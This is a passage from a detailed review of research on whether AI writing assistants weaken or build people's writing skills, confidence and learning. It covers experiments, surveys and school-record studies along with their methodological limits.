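Shaw and Nave's results are harder to explain as a shift of effort to checking. The chatbot saved people the work of solving the puzzle, and testing an answer like "10 cents" takes a few seconds. If people had put the saved effort into checking, they should have caught more of the wrong answers. In the laboratory experiment that KQED described, students who revised essays with ChatGPT also spent less time evaluating their work. Some writers do move their effort to checking, but this doesn't seem to happen by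 default.

### Kinds of reliance among student writers

Averages like these can hide large differences between writers. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at a public US university and interviewed 14. Hossain sorted students by how much control they kept over the ideas in their work and how critically they evaluated the AI's output. The largest group (34%) were "strategic" users, who used AI deliberately and judged its output. Another 31% were "instrumental", 30% were "dialogic", and only 4.5% were "dependent", meaning that the AI displaced their own thinking.

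Hossain's main complaint is that researchers usually measure how often students use AI, which is a poor guide to how they use it. One student might ask a model to test a paragraph's coherence and challenge a doubtful claim, while another builds a whole paper on its first answer, yet both could easily report the same frequency of use. In Hossain's data, students' knowledge of AI predicted which type of user they were, whereas their beliefs about its value predicted how heavily they relied on it.

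Strategic users scored lowest on every measure of writing outcomes, but the questions were mostly about what students achieve by using AI. A careful student who does more of the work alone will therefore score low, however good the essay is.

The small share of dependent users is encouraging but hard to trust, because it comes from students' reports of their own habits, and few students like to say they rely on an assistant to do their thinking.

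### When a whole draft arrives at once

Most of these studies attribute disengagement to something about the writer, such as trust, motivation or knowledge. *Procedural Collapse* (Kim and Mei, 2026) attributes it to the way assistants deliver text. Someone writing alone sketches a structure, drafts a paragraph, notices a mismatch and revises, dealing with one level of the text at a time. An assistant returns a finished draft in which the argument, evidence, order and wording all need checking at once. According to Kim and Mei, this is more than people can hold in mind, so they settle for the easiest check, whether the text looks complete. On this account, even a writer who intends to check the whole draft may lose track halfway through.

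Kim and Mei present no new data, but their argument implies that engagement should fall as demands on memory rise, whatever the writer's motivation. Some workers in Lee and colleagues' survey wanted to improve the AI's output but couldn't, which is at least consistent with a problem that goes beyond laziness. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, incentives and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers, but a one-line puzzle puts little strain on memory, so the experiment doesn't test Kim and Mei's prediction. Kim and Mei suggest that assistants first ask about the writer's goals, then offer an outline to revise before producing any prose.

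### Planted errors, edit logs and reading time

Observing whether writers check the assistant's text is more direct than asking them. Edit logs record what a writer changed, but on their own they can suggest more or less checking than took place. The charity's researcher thought carefully and made no edits, while someone could make many edits by replacing "help" with "assist" throughout a false paragraph without checking its claims.

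Reading time helps to distinguish the researcher from the press officer. Most adults need around 50 seconds to read 200 words, so a writer who accepts a paragraph of that length after four seconds can't have read it properly. A long pause is much weaker evidence that the writer did read it, as is also true of pauses in keystroke logs.

The experimenter can learn more by planting an error, such as a false figure or a contradiction, in the assistant's draft and seeing whether the writer corrects it, much as Shaw and Nave did with their wrong answers. A writer who misses the error may have been careless or may not have known enough to spot it. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can tell a second, randomly chosen group that the draft contains an error and ask them to find it. If 80% of this group find the error but only 30% of the first group correct it, most of the first group's misses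 come from not looking.

The same method could test Kim and Mei's prediction. Every writer would get the same draft containing errors and be paid for each error they caught. Some would receive the draft whole and others in stages, starting with the outline. If Kim and Mei are right, the writers who receive it in stages will catch more errors.

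## Unassisted writing soon after using an assistant

Someone who writes badly once the assistant is gone may have lost a skill, may never have acquired it, or may only be doing worse for a short time. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after years with an automated system come close to a case of deskilling. The programmers who did worse on a quiz after coding with an assistant failed to acquire a skill, since the assistant had done the practice for them. A short-term decrement is a more modest finding, because people who do worse soon after the assistance ends may be back to normal the next morning.

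*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which some of about 1,000 high-school students were randomly given access to the language model GPT-4 while they practised. Those with access did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in the exam, which everyone took without AI. They were still learning the material, so this is another case of failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one.

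Researchers need different evidence for each of these effects. A single session is enough to detect a short-term decrement. To detect a failure to acquire skill, they can compare learners who had the assistant with learners who didn't, once both groups should have mastered the material. Establishing deskilling requires a score from before people began to rely on the assistant, another from months or years later, and ideally a third after they have had time to get back into practice.

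### The withdrawal test, step by step

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, ran an unusually complete withdrawal test of writing. They recruited 900 Chinese-speaking students and early-career workers online and took them through five steps in one sitting:

1. Baseline: everyone wrote a short essay without AI on whether schools should replace paper homework with electronic homework. The score shows how well each person wrote beforehand, so the researchers could adjust for it.
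2. Random assignment: chance decided whether a person would adopt AI text, question it, or write without AI.
3. Practice: everyone had up to 15 minutes to write 300 to 500 words under the rules of their group. Half wrote about banning private cars from city centres and half about a four-day working week.
4. Removal: some 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote about the other topic without AI.
5. Blind scoring: two raters gave each essay a score from 1 to 7 for its reasoning, without knowing the writer's group or whether the essay came from before or after the removal.

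Leaving out any of these steps would make a poor score harder to interpret. Without a group that never used AI in the session, for example, tiredness on the second essay would look like harm from the assistant. If the topic stayed the same, people could repeat the AI's arguments from memory. Raters who knew which writers had used AI might mark them down because they expected a decline.

Losing the assistant can be upsetting in itself, which complicates testing soon after its removal. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a small pilot study with Korean undergraduates, participants reported anxiety and uncertainty when the researchers reduced the AI's help. A student who writes badly when the help suddenly stops may write well after a few days without it.

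### Adopting the AI's essay, or starting with one's own position

In the essay experiment, both groups with AI used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. One group had to let the AI write the essay and change its text as little as possible. Writers in the other group got access to the AI only after submitting a position and an outline of three to five points. They then compared their points with the AI's, recorded at least one disagreement, decided which side had the better case, and rewrote the essay in their own words.

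On the second essay, people who had adopted AI text scored 0.38 points lower for reasoning than people who had written the first essay alone (95% CI 0.18 to 0.59 points lower; d = −0.28). If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the average person in the adopting group scored lower than about 61% of the other group. The adopting group's essays also covered a narrower range of ideas, though the raters found them no less original.

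Writers who had started with their own position scored 0.21 points higher when writing alone than the group without AI, but this difference could be due to chance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. While they still had the AI, their essays had scored 0.78 points higher for reasoning than those of the adopting group. Writers who started with their own position therefore did better than the adopting group both with the AI and later without it, and their approach took about one extra minute.

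The main analysis covers only 659 of the 900 people. Liu, Guo and colleagues excluded 20% of the people who had to start with their own position, 24% of those who had to adopt AI text, and 35% of the group without AI. Such uneven exclusions can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the remaining groups may no longer be alike. Most of the reasons for exclusion, such as failing an attention check or not finishing the second essay, applied to every group and were about equally common in each.

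The imbalance came from an extra check on the group without AI. The researchers removed 69 participants whose essays looked AI-written, with implausibly fluent prose and typical chatbot phrasing. They made these decisions together instead of comparing independent judgements, and nobody knows how accurate such judgements are.

This is a weak procedure, but it doesn't seem to have produced the result. The 69 people scored about the same on the second essay as the rest of their group (3.86 against 3.81), so putting them back leaves the gap at 0.38 points. The researchers also estimated the missing scores statistically and analysed all 900 people, which gave a gap of 0.39. Finally, they tested unfavourable assumptions about the 95 people who never finished the second essay. The gap stopped being significant only if they assumed that dropouts from the adopting group would have written better than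 80% of that group and that dropouts from the group without AI would have written worse than 80% of theirs.

Undetected cheating is harder to rule out, since people took part online. But if the people who had just used AI were more tempted to use it again on the second essay, their scores would be too high and the measured gap would be too small.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The group without AI had just written a whole essay unaided and the adopting group hadn't, so the group without AI may have scored higher only because it was warmed up. A warm-up should have raised that group's scores above the baseline, but they hardly changed (−0.02 points), while the adopting group's fell by 0.49. This is evidence against the warm-up explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the baseline essay was much shorter and tiredness may have cancelled out the benefit of practice. Liu, Guo and colleagues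 think the most useful addition would be a fourth group that spends the first part of the session on an unrelated task.

People are very unlikely to lose a skill in one sitting when it took years to build. Participants may have kept working in the same shallow way after being told to accept whatever the AI wrote, or reused the template they had just adopted. The researchers mention both possibilities and decline to call their result deskilling.

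### Why it might help to think first

People remember material they produce themselves better than material they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. This would explain the essay results. Coming up with three reasons for banning cars gives a writer practice at finding reasons, which an essay about the working week also requires. Someone who pastes in three reasons from the AI misses that practice.

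The writers who started with their own position also compared arguments, settled disagreements and rewrote the text, and any of these activities could have made the difference. Adjusting for time spent or self-reported effort hardly changed the gap between the adopting group and the group without AI, so extra time alone probably doesn't explain it. To isolate the value of thinking first, an experiment would have to keep total time and effort the same and vary only who comes up with the argument. It would also be useful to give people a counterargument from a human after they had written their own position, to see whether the AI matters at all.

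Even with the interface lock, only 78% of the writers in that group submitted an acceptable outline before they got access to the AI. In everyday use, without a lock, the figure would presumably be much lower.

### Learning from a good example

In the cover-letter experiments by Lira and colleagues, by contrast, people who practised with AI later wrote better letters without it. Before practising, everyone learnt five principles of professional writing: use fewer words, make the text easy to read, make it easy to navigate, format it sparingly, and make it easy for the reader to respond. The AI tool rewrote letters according to the same principles, so people could see them applied, for example in a rambling letter cut to half its length.

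In a follow-up test one day later, people who had practised with the tool still did better than people who had practised alone (d = 0.41). But people who had practised alone did no better in that test than people who had not practised at all (d = 0.05, not significant), even though an AI had given them one suggestion for improving their practice letter. About four minutes of rewriting had taught them almost nothing, so the tool was compared with a weak form of practice.

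In another experiment, 2,997 people first rewrote a letter alone. The next day they improved it using the AI tool, a professional editor's comments and rewritten version, or examples and tips they found through Google. On a new letter without help, the AI group scored higher than the editor group (d = 0.20) and the Google group (d = 0.46). Yet judges who chose which applicants to interview picked letters from the AI group and the editor group equally often, 51% of the time.

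A further experiment with 2,003 people suggests that the benefit came from seeing a good example. During the practice phase, some participants typed nothing and only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, which they couldn't edit. The letters they wrote later that day and the next day were better than those of people who had practised alone, and about as good as those of people who had practised with the tool.

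People can evidently learn something about writing from a finished text, at least when the text shows what they need to learn. A reader can see that a sentence is short or that the main request comes first. Lira and colleagues are less confident about mathematics and programming, where a correct answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. An essay's argument may be similar, because the finished paragraph doesn't show the weaker reasons the writer considered and rejected.

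The scoring also favoured the tool's style. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rate each letter on the five principles, and its ratings agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other (correlations of 0.70 and 0.74). But the lesson, the tool and the ratings all reflected the same standard of good writing, so someone who copied the tool's short bulleted lists would score well. The judges' slight preference for the AI group's letters over those of people who had practised alone is better evidence, because the judges didn't have to apply the five principles.

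### Giving up once the AI is gone

Writing alone requires persistence as well as skill, and people who get used to instant answers might give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people in the United States.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 with access to the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". They then lost access to the assistant without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Former AI users solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

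These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, since the assistant could get even the weakest participants through the practice problems. The group without AI had therefore lost more of its weakest members before the two groups were compared.

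For the second experiment, the researchers screened people with an unaided pretest instead. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost an aid. Former AI users solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the other group. This gap was much smaller than in the first experiment but still significant. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer significant.

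In both arithmetic experiments, skipped problems account for about half of the gap, and wrong answers for the rest. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping. Some people who skipped a problem might have solved it if they had tried, in which case the assistant affected their willingness to work more than their ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. They did not test this explanation directly.

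The third experiment used multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, such as two opposing views on whether esports are sports. After losing the assistant, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% among people who had never had it. This task is closer to writing than fractions are because it involves following an argument, but participants didn't have to write one.

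How well people later worked alone seemed to depend a good deal on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the people who had the assistant said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. However, participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for answers may already have been less inclined to persevere. A pretest of three easy fraction problems would hardly reveal that.

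### Studying a topic with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found results more favourable to AI using a task closer to ordinary coursework. They gave 210 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and roughly two-thirds of those students did. On a short test immediately afterwards, taken without outside help, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the others.

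Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 40% of this immediate gain. About 18% of the students who had been allowed to use AI broke the rules during the tests, compared with about 5% of those without it. The result from a week later is therefore more interesting. On a longer test with new questions, the students who had been allowed AI still led by 0.27 standard deviations, according to the table of results. The paper's text gives the lead as 0.20.

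A week after the first session, everyone also wrote a new essay on the same topic without AI. Human graders scored the former AI group 0.58 points higher out of ten, and an AI grader scored it 0.42 points higher. Only the AI grader's difference clearly passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the figures in the text are again smaller than those in the table. The essay results cover only 150 of the 204 students who came back. Even if the improvement is real, it may have come from knowing more about carbon capture rather than from better writing skills.

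Contractor and Reyes also sorted the students' chats by purpose. Students who asked for explanations or feedback wrote better essays a week later than the group without AI, by 0.44 standard deviations. Students who asked the AI to draft text did no better than that group (−0.09), although their essays had scored higher while they had its help. The students chose these uses themselves, and those who did both count in both groups, so the comparison doesn't establish that explanations or feedback caused the improvement. The results do match the arithmetic experiment, where people who asked for hints kept up and people who asked for answers fell behind.

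### What could reconcile the results

Such disagreement is common in this field. Contractor and Reyes looked for comparable experiments with an unassisted test and a group without AI. They found nine estimates in four studies, ranging from −0.19 to 0.42 standard deviations, which is about as wide a spread as in the results above.

| What people did with AI | Unassisted test | Time until test | Difference from people without AI, in standard deviations |
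| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted an AI essay | Essay on another topic | 15–20 minutes | −0.28 |
| Took a position, then questioned the AI | Essay on another topic | 15–20 minutes | Slightly higher, possibly by chance |
| Rewrote a cover letter with a tool | Rewriting another letter | Minutes | +0.38 |
| Looked at a letter rewritten by AI | Rewriting another letter | Minutes | +0.37 |
| Solved fractions with a chatbot | Three more fractions | None | −0.45 and −0.20 |
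| Answered reading questions with a chatbot | Three more questions | None | −0.42 |
| Studied a topic with ChatGPT | Questions on the topic | Minutes, then a week | +0.25, then +0.27 |

Much of the difference probably comes from whether what participants could learn in one task applied to the next. In the cover-letter experiments, they rewrote a bad letter that already contained everything the applicant had to say. Five principles and one good example can help a lot with that, because the same changes improve almost any letter. An argumentative essay requires the writer to come up with reasons, and an AI's good reasons for banning cars from the city centre are of little use in a later essay on whether people should work four days a week.

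The way people used the AI also matters, and the essay experiment provides the best evidence of this because the researchers assigned the uses at random. In the letter experiment, people who only looked at a rewritten letter learnt as much as those who practised with the tool, which suggests that people don't always have to produce something themselves in order to learn. However, those who only looked at the letter had already taken a short lesson and tried to rewrite a letter alone in the pretest, so they may have known what to look for in the example. If so, the two experiments agree more than they seem to, since in both the people who did well had made some attempt of their own before they saw what the AI could do.

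The practice that AI replaced also differed. People who practised cover letters alone for four minutes gained almost nothing, while people who practised fractions alone worked through 11 or 12 problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake. One of the final problems had also appeared during practice, which gave an advantage to anyone who had solved it unaided. An assistant does more damage when the practice it replaces is more useful.

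The tests also measured different abilities. Someone who argues badly can write a clear, well-formatted letter, and a good score on facts about CRISPR is weak evidence of writing ability. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people answered a work email with or without AI, then had to explain the root cause of the problem without AI, as if their boss had not yet read the reply. This tests whether people understand the reply they have just sent, and someone could fail it and still write a good email the next day.

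### From one session to daily use

None of these experiments tested people who had used an assistant every working day for a year. The essay experiment deliberately compared two extremes: adopting everything the AI produces and writing an outline before opening it. Most writers fall between these, and many do a bit of both within one document. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that the effect may be smaller or absent for such writers.

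A writer's decline over a year may not equal the drop after one session multiplied by the number of sessions. If the drop comes from a passing state of mind, it may disappear overnight, and a daily user would be slightly worse after each session without declining over the years. Conversely, a single session may do no measurable harm to an experienced writer, while three years without drafting a paragraph might do a lot. Neither a test after 20 minutes nor one the next day can distinguish between these cases.

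Gains may fade or stop growing in the same way. Lira and colleagues let people use the tool only once, so they don't know whether people would keep learning with repeated use. In the Middlebury experiment, students with low grades gained the most from AI at first (0.40 standard deviations), but their advantage had almost vanished a week later (0.03). The groups were small, so this may be chance, but it shows that an immediate test could be misleading.

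Testing people who already use AI creates a further problem. Liu, Guo and colleagues recruited only people who used it for mental work, so even the "no-AI" group were regular users who went without it for an hour. If two years of use had already made all of them worse writers, random assignment would have spread the damage evenly across the groups, and the experiment would have missed it. One remedy, suggested in the Korean pilot study, is to record how much each participant normally relies on AI and compare those with similar reliance. That would help, but heavy and light users differ in other ways too, so detecting slow damage would still require testing the same writers repeatedly over months.

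## Writers followed over months and years

Someone who writes badly alone after two years with an assistant may have lost skill by using it, or may have started using it because they already struggled to write alone. A single test can't distinguish these explanations, but a series of tests that began before the person used the assistant could. It would show whether any decline came before or after heavy use, and whether it kept growing, levelled off or disappeared.

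Researchers who test writers repeatedly also have to estimate how the same people would have written without the assistant, because people change over two years for reasons unrelated to AI. Students, for example, are supposed to improve. The long studies differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

### Eight weeks in six classes

Chen's study followed 168 Chinese undergraduates in six classes on academic writing in English over eight weeks. All the students first wrote a supervised essay without AI, then three assignments under their class's rules. Two classes never used AI. Two had "bounded" support: students could ask ChatGPT for alternative outlines, weaknesses in a draft or help with the language, but not for complete paragraphs, final thesis statements or full counterarguments. They also had to record and explain what they did with each suggestion. The last two classes had open access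 and could ask for anything. In Week 8, all the students had an hour in a supervised computer room to write about a new topic without AI, the internet, notes or a dictionary.

Two raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from. The reasoning score covers depth of argument, use of evidence, judgement and revision.

| Group | Quality at the start | Quality of assignments | Quality in Week 8 | Reasoning at the start | Reasoning in Week 8 |
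| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 3.22 | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.16 | 3.60 |
| Bounded AI | 3.25 | 3.83 | 3.88 | 3.21 | 3.83 |
| Open AI | 3.20 | 4.02 | 3.59 | 3.17 | 3.43 |

The open group wrote the best assignments but the weakest final essays. In Week 8, after adjustment for initial differences, the bounded group outscored the open group by 0.27 points for quality, 0.35 for reasoning and 0.42 for depth of argument alone. The group without AI scored between the two, and its quality score was much closer to the open group's.

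When writing without AI, all three groups did better at the end than at the start, so there is no sign of deskilling. Writing quality rose by 0.39 points in the group with open access to AI and by 0.44 in the group without AI, which is hardly a difference. Reasoning rose by 0.26 and 0.44 points respectively. At worst, students with open access learned to argue more slowly than they would have without AI, which is a failure to acquire skill rather than a loss of it.

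It's less clear why the bounded group did best. The open group wrote about 56% of their text themselves, compared with 78% in the bounded group, and spent about 40 minutes drafting instead of 48, so they had less practice. But the bounded group also had to justify every change that came from a suggestion. That might help students even if the suggestions came from a classmate, and Chen had no group that justified changes without AI.

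The number of classes is a bigger problem. Each of the two teachers taught one class of each kind, so a better teacher can't explain the gap, but a livelier class could. If the rules made no difference and the four classes with AI differed a little for other reasons, the two bounded classes would still take the top two places one time in six. Chen's test also takes the size of the gaps into account, but its p-values for the Week 8 results run from 0.050 to 0.063, at or just above the usual threshold. If the 112 students with AI had been independent of one another, gaps of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Adding more classes would therefore help answer the question much more than adding students to the same six.

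The final essay also came within about a week of the last assignment with AI, so the study can't show whether the open group later caught up.

### Which comes first, low confidence or heavy use?

In *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, Du and Yu (2026) surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature at three universities in February, April, September and November 2025. Each time, the students rated how much they relied on AI for literary writing, for example to come up with ideas, and how confident they were that they could write poems, prose and short stories themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students how to use AI.

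Students who rely more on AI tend to be less confident. Students who let AI do the writing may miss the successes that build confidence, or students who already doubt themselves may use AI to avoid starting from a blank page. The four-week survey by Zhu and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

Surveying people more often doesn't automatically solve this. If some students are always anxious and always lean on AI, their reliance in February will predict low confidence in April even if neither causes the other. Du and Yu therefore used a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student. It splits every score into three parts:

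score = average on that occasion + the person's stable level + a passing deviation

Take a student whose confidence is usually half a point above average. If the average in April is 3.2, we would expect this student to score 3.7. A score of 3.3 is therefore a deviation of −0.4, even though the student is still more confident than most. The stable level is the "random intercept" in the model's name. The "cross-lagged" part tests whether a deviation in one rating predicts a deviation in the other at the next survey:

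deviation in reliance now = a × last deviation in reliance + b × last deviation in confidence + remainder

A matching equation predicts confidence from earlier reliance.

When a student's confidence fell one standard deviation below its usual level, their reliance on AI tended to be about 0.28 standard deviations above its usual level at the next survey (estimated b = −0.276). Greater reliance also tended to come before slightly lower confidence, but this result could be due to chance (estimate = −0.085, p = 0.072).

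Reliance may still harm confidence. Du and Yu simulated 2,000 surveys of the same size in which the true effect was −0.085, and only 53% of them detected it. They estimate that a study would need about 700 students to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.01, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to one about two-thirds as strong as the effect in the other direction. Among the 298 students who completed all four surveys, the estimate was −0.100 and was statistically significant (p = 0.037). Because significance depends on how researchers handle the 89 dropouts, the result can't settle whether reliance harms confidence.

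The model controls for whatever stays constant about a student, but events can still bias its estimates. A harsh mark in March, for example, could lower a student's confidence and also make the student worry about grades and turn to AI for the next assignment.

Confidence is also different from writing skill, which Du and Yu didn't test. A demanding tutor may lower students' confidence while improving their writing. People can also be overconfident, as they were in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

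The finding may be most useful as a warning about other studies. If low confidence leads people to use AI, and some of them are in fact weaker writers, then heavy users will write worse without AI than light users do, even if AI has not harmed their skills.

### Pupils who started using AI at different times

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses exam results instead of self-ratings, and has far more data. It covers 30 months of school records, up to June 2025, for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. Hardly any of the pupils used generative AI at the start, and about 80% did by the end. The pupils reported when they had started using it, and the researchers linked these dates to homework, monthly closed-book exams and the entrance exams for high school and college.

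Comparing users with non-users has the usual problem that the groups may have differed all along, and comparing users with their own earlier results isn't safe either, because exams can get harder or easier. A method called difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. In this invented example, 100 is the average score of pupils who aren't using AI:

| | Before | Six months later | Change |
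| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils who started using AI | 103 | 84 | −19 |
| Pupils who never used AI | 100 | 101 | +1 |

The users' scores fell by 19 points while the non-users' rose by 1, so the estimated effect of AI is −19 − 1 = −20 points. This assumes that, without AI, the users' scores would have changed by as much as the non-users' did. Because pupils started using AI at different times, Strömberg and colleagues did this calculation separately for each starting month, always comparing users with pupils who never took up AI, and then averaged the results.

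They found that six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and an assignment took about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam. All these percentages are relative to the average score of pupils who weren't using AI.

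In the monthly exams, the loss was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then levelled off. The effect on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size. Entrance exams cover several years of material, and a pupil who took up AI in January 2025 had learnt most of it without AI. The slower effect therefore suggests that pupils failed to learn new material, rather than losing what they already knew. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies underestimate the long-run loss.

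Scores fell least in language subjects, by 17% in English and 9% in Chinese, compared with averages of about 22% in science and mathematics and 27% in the social sciences. These figures are for whole exams, which test much more than composition, so the effect on writing could be larger or smaller.

The pupils who lost most seem to have had AI do their homework for them. After more than five months of use, 81% of users finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than any non-user. Users who took as long as non-users got similar exam results. The loss also rose with use, from 5% among pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more. Pupils chose how to use AI, so this isn't proof, but it is consistent with the same-day experiments in which people who asked for answers fell behind.

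### Can the loss really be that large?

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores amounts to 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would score below about 92% of non-users. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the effect extraordinarily large and contrasts it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

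The loss looks large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's results over seven to nine subjects. Such averages vary less from pupil to pupil than results in a single subject, so the same fall is larger when measured in standard deviations. In mathematics alone the loss was still large, at 0.84 standard deviations.

It's also puzzling that pupils lost so much when they saved only two to three hours of homework a week, or 5–6% of their total study time. The researchers suggest that homework is unusually effective practice, and that pupils who hand over their weekend homework probably hand over other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them.

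The method also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the users' scores would have changed in the same way as the non-users'. The two groups did almost equally well in the ten months before the users started, which supports this assumption. Their earlier scores also give no sign that pupils took up AI because their marks were falling, although their confidence could have fallen even if their marks did not.

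But similar earlier trends can't rule out that the result comes from some other event that happens just as a pupil starts using AI. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents move away for work, and who may then both start using AI and do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils in their sample lost more than 20% over six months while not using AI. If events like this were the main cause, there should have been many more such cases in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils had not started using AI. This is a good reply, and Demombynes accepts that such events probably explain very little of the result.

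The starting dates are a weaker point. In June 2025, pupils had to say when they had first used AI, which for some was more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to check when they had registered with each app, but nobody knows how many did. Scores did not start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if pupils had generally given dates that were too late. But some pupils may have inferred the date from their marks, choosing the term when those marks fell. Their scores would then appear to fall just after they took up AI, whatever the real cause.

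The two-year results for entrance exams are less reliable than the monthly ones. Pupils who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, before the popular Chinese app Doubao came out. Few pupils used AI that early, and those who did may have been unusual. Each pupil also took an entrance exam only once or twice, so the researchers couldn't check those results for parallel trends.

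### Many short studies and one long trial

Most other research is more favourable to AI, but very few of the studies last long. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, reviewed 75 studies of AI in education, most of them randomised experiments, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. This count gives a test taken after an hour the same weight as one taken after a year. Meta-analyses don't solve the problem either. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education.

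Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University identified 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of 1,686 for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when it produced work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026), reporting on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, noted that almost all the findings came with caveats.

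Researchers who found that learning gains persisted had checked only three days to a week later, and Walker and colleagues say there is still no evidence on whether AI produces lasting gains. A few studies ran longer, including one of a five-month programming course in Taiwan. But all the students on that course had the same AI tutor, and the experiment varied only how the tutor ordered the exercises.

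Research on second-language writing has the same gap. Feng, Li and Zhang (2025) reviewed work from 2014 to 2024 in *What does AI bring to second language writing?* and found that researchers favoured short experiments.

One small randomised trial followed writers for six months. It recruited 24 international students who had recently arrived in the United States and were not native speakers of English. All of them got Microsoft Editor, which corrects and suggests wording, and a randomly chosen group also got the chatbot Copilot and monthly emails encouraging them to use it. Every month, the students took a vocabulary test, wrote an essay and reported how they had used AI. *Does using LLMs in daily life help or hinder learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) described the design and some findings from the first month, and Li and colleagues have since reported the full six months on a conference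 poster.

The researchers couldn't answer the trial's main question because the two groups ended up using chatbots about equally often. They wrote that "manipulating tool use is extremely hard". Over the six months, the students' essays improved in ideas and fluency but not in accuracy, and their vocabulary scores didn't change significantly. How often students used AI had no clear relationship with their scores. Students who said they examined its suggestions closely had larger vocabularies and better ideas in their essays than those who skimmed and accepted them, but careful students might do better with or without AI. Only 15 of the 24 students took part in the final survey.

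A simple formula shows how much damage it does when the control group uses AI too:

expected difference = true effect × (share using AI in one group − share using AI in the other)

Suppose chatbots lower writing scores by 0.30 standard deviations, and 90% of the treatment group and 80% of the control group use one. The expected difference between the groups is then only 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers would need about a hundred times as many participants to detect it as they would if everyone in one group used a chatbot and nobody in the other did.

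Teachers can forbid AI on a course, as Chen did, but students in the classes without AI may still have used it for other courses. Observational studies also have trouble finding a comparison group that hasn't used AI, because non-users are becoming scarce. In the Chinese county, only about a fifth of pupils said in June 2025 that they had never used generative AI, and pupils who haven't used it when most of their classmates have may be unusual in other ways.

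### Dropouts and changing tools

Long studies lose participants, which can bias the results if those who leave differ from those who stay. For example, if students whose writing is getting worse stop answering surveys, the results will understate any decline in the full group. Du and Yu lost 23% of their students over the year and checked for this bias unusually carefully. Students who dropped out had initially rated their reliance and confidence about the same as those who stayed. Among students who answered at least the first two surveys, early changes in either rating didn't predict who would leave later. What happened to the dropouts after they left is unknown.

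School records avoid most of this problem, because pupils take exams whether or not they care about a study. But Strömberg and colleagues surveyed only pupils who were enrolled in June 2025. If heavy AI use had led some pupils to leave school before then, the study would have missed them and understated the harm.

Writing assistants also change during a study. Chen had everyone use the same version of ChatGPT in the same way, which is feasible for a few weeks. Du and Yu didn't record which tools their students used, so a student who gave the same rating in February and November may have been describing quite different kinds of help.

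In the Chinese schools, the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar trend when they followed only pupils who had started in October 2022, so differences between earlier and later users don't fully explain it. They suggest that pupils or teachers may have adapted, but the tools had also improved a great deal, and the data can't separate these explanations. If the harm of an assistant takes ten years to measure, the assistant may well be out of use by the time the results appear.

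### Adults who already wrote well

Nearly everyone in these studies was still learning. Deskilling in the strict sense is best studied in adults who could already write well before they had an assistant, and there is very little evidence about them. Doctors who lost access to AI help are a closer parallel than students, but their skill was spotting growths on a screen rather than writing.

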